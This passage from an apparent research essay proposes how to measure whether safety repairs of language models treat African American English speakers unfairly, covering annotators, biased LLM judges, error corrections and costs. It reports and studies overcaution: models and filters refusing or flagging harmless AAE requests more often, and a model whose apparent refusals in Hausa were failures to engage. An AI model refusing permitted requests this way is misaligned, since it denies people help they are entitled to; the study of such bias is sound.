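Tests with identity terms are easier to build because researchers can keep a request constant and change only the group it names, as Khorramrouz and Levy did with requests for abuse. For a reclaimed slur, the closest match is the same sentence with a neutral name for the group, and someone has to decide which uses of the slur are harmless.

Dorn and colleagues gave that decision to gender-queer annotators and told them whether the writer belonged to the group. But even these annotators may not have an insider's view of every word. All four annotators who answered a survey about themselves identified with "queer", but only one identified with a slur aimed at transgender people that also appeared in the test. A study should match annotators to particular words as well as to a broad community.

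Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 cases in which one annotator called a post harmful and another called it harmless. This makes a classifier simpler to score, but it loses the cases where a developer most needs to know that the community is divided. A repair study could keep these cases and report them separately.

A test should also put several slurs into each sentence in turn. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, the choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when the models had only basic instructions. A test with a single slur might therefore mostly measure a model's reaction to that word.

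### Judges with biases of their own

Testing three models on 800 harmless and 800 harmful requests in each of two varieties produces 9,600 answers. Most researchers would have another language model sort them, and that model could also be biased against AAE.

Telling an LLM judge about the speaker may not change its verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their default judgments. A judge that labels a slur harmful might still do so when told that the speaker belongs to the group it targets.

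LLM judges are more reliable on some questions than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six judges' verdicts changed when answers were translated into five languages. On requests about violence and crime, the judges were consistent about whether an answer was a refusal, but most were much less consistent about whether it was culturally sensitive.

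High agreement can also be misleading when refusals are rare. On requests for advice in fields such as finance, one judge gave the same verdict on refusal across languages 99.89% of the time, but its agreement beyond chance was zero because there were almost no refusals to identify. The same would happen with harmless requests if a model answered 95% of them. Researchers checking a judge should therefore include plenty of refusals. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) adds that judges which agree more with people aren't necessarily less influenced by a text's superficial features.

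The judge should never compare AAE and Mainstream English answers side by side. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that models attached more negative traits to AAE tweets when a Mainstream English version appeared next to them. It is safer to have the judge compare two models' answers to the same request, as Yoon and colleagues did. They had a native speaker of each of three languages repeat about 100 of the judge's comparisons. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. AAE speakers would need to check the judge's comparisons in the same way.

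*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's results for its known errors. Suppose the judge recognizes a share q₁ of real refusals and correctly clears a share q₀ of the other answers. If it labels a share p of all answers as refusals, the true share is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A difference in differences already removes part of the judge's error. If the judge mistakes 5% of helpful AAE answers for refusals, this inflates the tampered and restored models' refusal rates by nearly the same amount and almost cancels out. The error doesn't cancel if the repair changes how the model writes. For example, the restored model might open its AAE answers with a warning that the judge takes for a refusal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that researchers who use one correction for several models must justify it.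 People should therefore label some answers from each model in each variety.

### Costs that refusal rates miss

A model that misunderstands prompts can still get a perfect refusal rate. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, and counted every response as a refusal. But a second model rated 96.2% of those responses as low quality, and the researchers saw that the tested model often hadn't engaged with the prompt. The tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Such a complete failure is unlikely in African American English, but some apparent refusals could still be misunderstandings.

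Answers can also get worse without any refusal. On two of the three collections that Yoon and colleagues used, the models with and without safety training refused almost equally often, but the differences in helpfulness between languages remained. When both models answered, the judge's preferences depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were. A repair study should therefore have AAE speakers compare the tampered and restored models' answers without knowing which is which. Adding the problems from Lin and colleagues would also help, because they have known solutions and need no judge.

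Perplexity takes little extra work to measure. Researchers could calculate the perplexity ratio that Xu and colleagues used, before and after a repair, on a larger set of paired tweets. They should also measure how readily each model continues an AAE passage in AAE and in Mainstream English, to see whether the repair made the model more likely to correct a user's dialect.

A defense could also make it harder for a community to improve a model through fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the model with and without the defense on the same AAE messages and compare how much each one improves:

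Lost improvement = (gain without the defense) − (gain with the defense)

A similar test with Mainstream English messages on an unfamiliar subject would show whether the defense obstructs fine-tuning in general or mainly dialect training. Because order matters for re-alignment, researchers should also train a model on the dialect first and then re-align it, to see how much of the dialect skill survives. For an upload filter, they should record how many harmless messages it discards before training begins.

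*DiaLLM* (2026) trained several models on varieties of English, and its results suggest testing more than one model family. Further pretraining on dialect text disrupted general performance, which mostly recovered after the models were trained on example answers. Qwen was largely unaffected, while Gemma was affected most. *DiaLLM* also found that benchmark scores alone couldn't distinguish its training methods, so it examined the quality of the models' writing. A fine-tuning test for AAE should likewise measure understanding and writing separately.

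### Why both kinds of error belong in the result

Reporting only one kind of error can make a biased system look protective. In *Not Safe for All*, one filter for image prompts caught 71.6% of harmful prompts in Mainstream English and 88.1% in AAE, but it also flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Mainstream English and 32.4% in AAE. Both rates were about 17 points higher for AAE, so the filter was mostly flagging more AAE prompts, whether or not they were harmful. The same filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in Mainstream English, so researchers also shouldn't combine dialects into one group.

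A filter that rarely flags harmless sentences in a language may be failing to detect anything in that language. A keyword list tested by Sabadin and colleagues contained Hindi words only in Hindi's own script, so it missed every hateful sentence in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also flagged no harmless ones, which made Hindi look like the best-treated language in the test.

A repair study therefore needs a companion measure for harmful requests. If H is the share of them that a model refuses, then:

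Lost protection = [H(restored, Mainstream) − H(tampered, Mainstream)] − [H(restored, AAE) − H(tampered, AAE)]

Suppose the repair in the invented example also raised refusals of harmful requests from 20% to 95% in Mainstream English and from 20% to 85% in AAE. Protection would then improve by 10 points less in AAE, in addition to the six extra points of mistaken refusals. Yoon and colleagues found both weaker protection and more mistaken refusals in most of the non-English results. Requests for abuse about a group need a separate count because they mostly harm people other than the user.

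The two error rates still can't show whether a model has trouble telling harmful AAE requests from harmless ones or simply refuses too readily. To find out, researchers can measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to refusing a harmful request than to refusing a harmless one. If it does this as often in AAE as in Mainstream English, the developer may only need to adjust how readily the model refuses. If it does this less often in AAE, the model needs to learn more about the dialect, and making it more lenient would weaken protection against harmful requests.

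### What it would cost a developer

Developers of re-alignment methods already have the three models, because they compare safety before and after repair. The measurement requires 9,600 short answers, far fewer than the 7.1 million responses in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. Sabadin and colleagues ran their two larger guard models on a single rented graphics processor. Repeating the repair and adding the misspelled requests would multiply the work, but it would still take little computing compared with training a model.

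Most of the expense is people's time. Someone has to write 1,600 requests in AAE, somewhat more than the 1,216 problems that 13 speakers rewrote for Lin and colleagues. To check the judge, people also have to label 1,200 answers, 100 from each model for each type of request in each variety. Developers could share the cost of a common test set. Its owners would have to keep part of it private and refresh the set, since models may otherwise learn the answers from the web.

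Pretraining filters are more expensive to study, but O'Brien and colleagues had already trained models with and without theirs, so testing those models on dialects would have required only prompts and answers. Training another model on a random sample the same size as the filtered data would be expensive. Outsiders can't run this test on most commercial models because they have no access to a version without the defense, so the companies would have to run it themselves.

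A developer with little money could start with 200 machine-converted requests and one repaired model. This test would probably detect a very large disadvantage for AAE speakers, but a result near zero wouldn't rule out a difference of several points.
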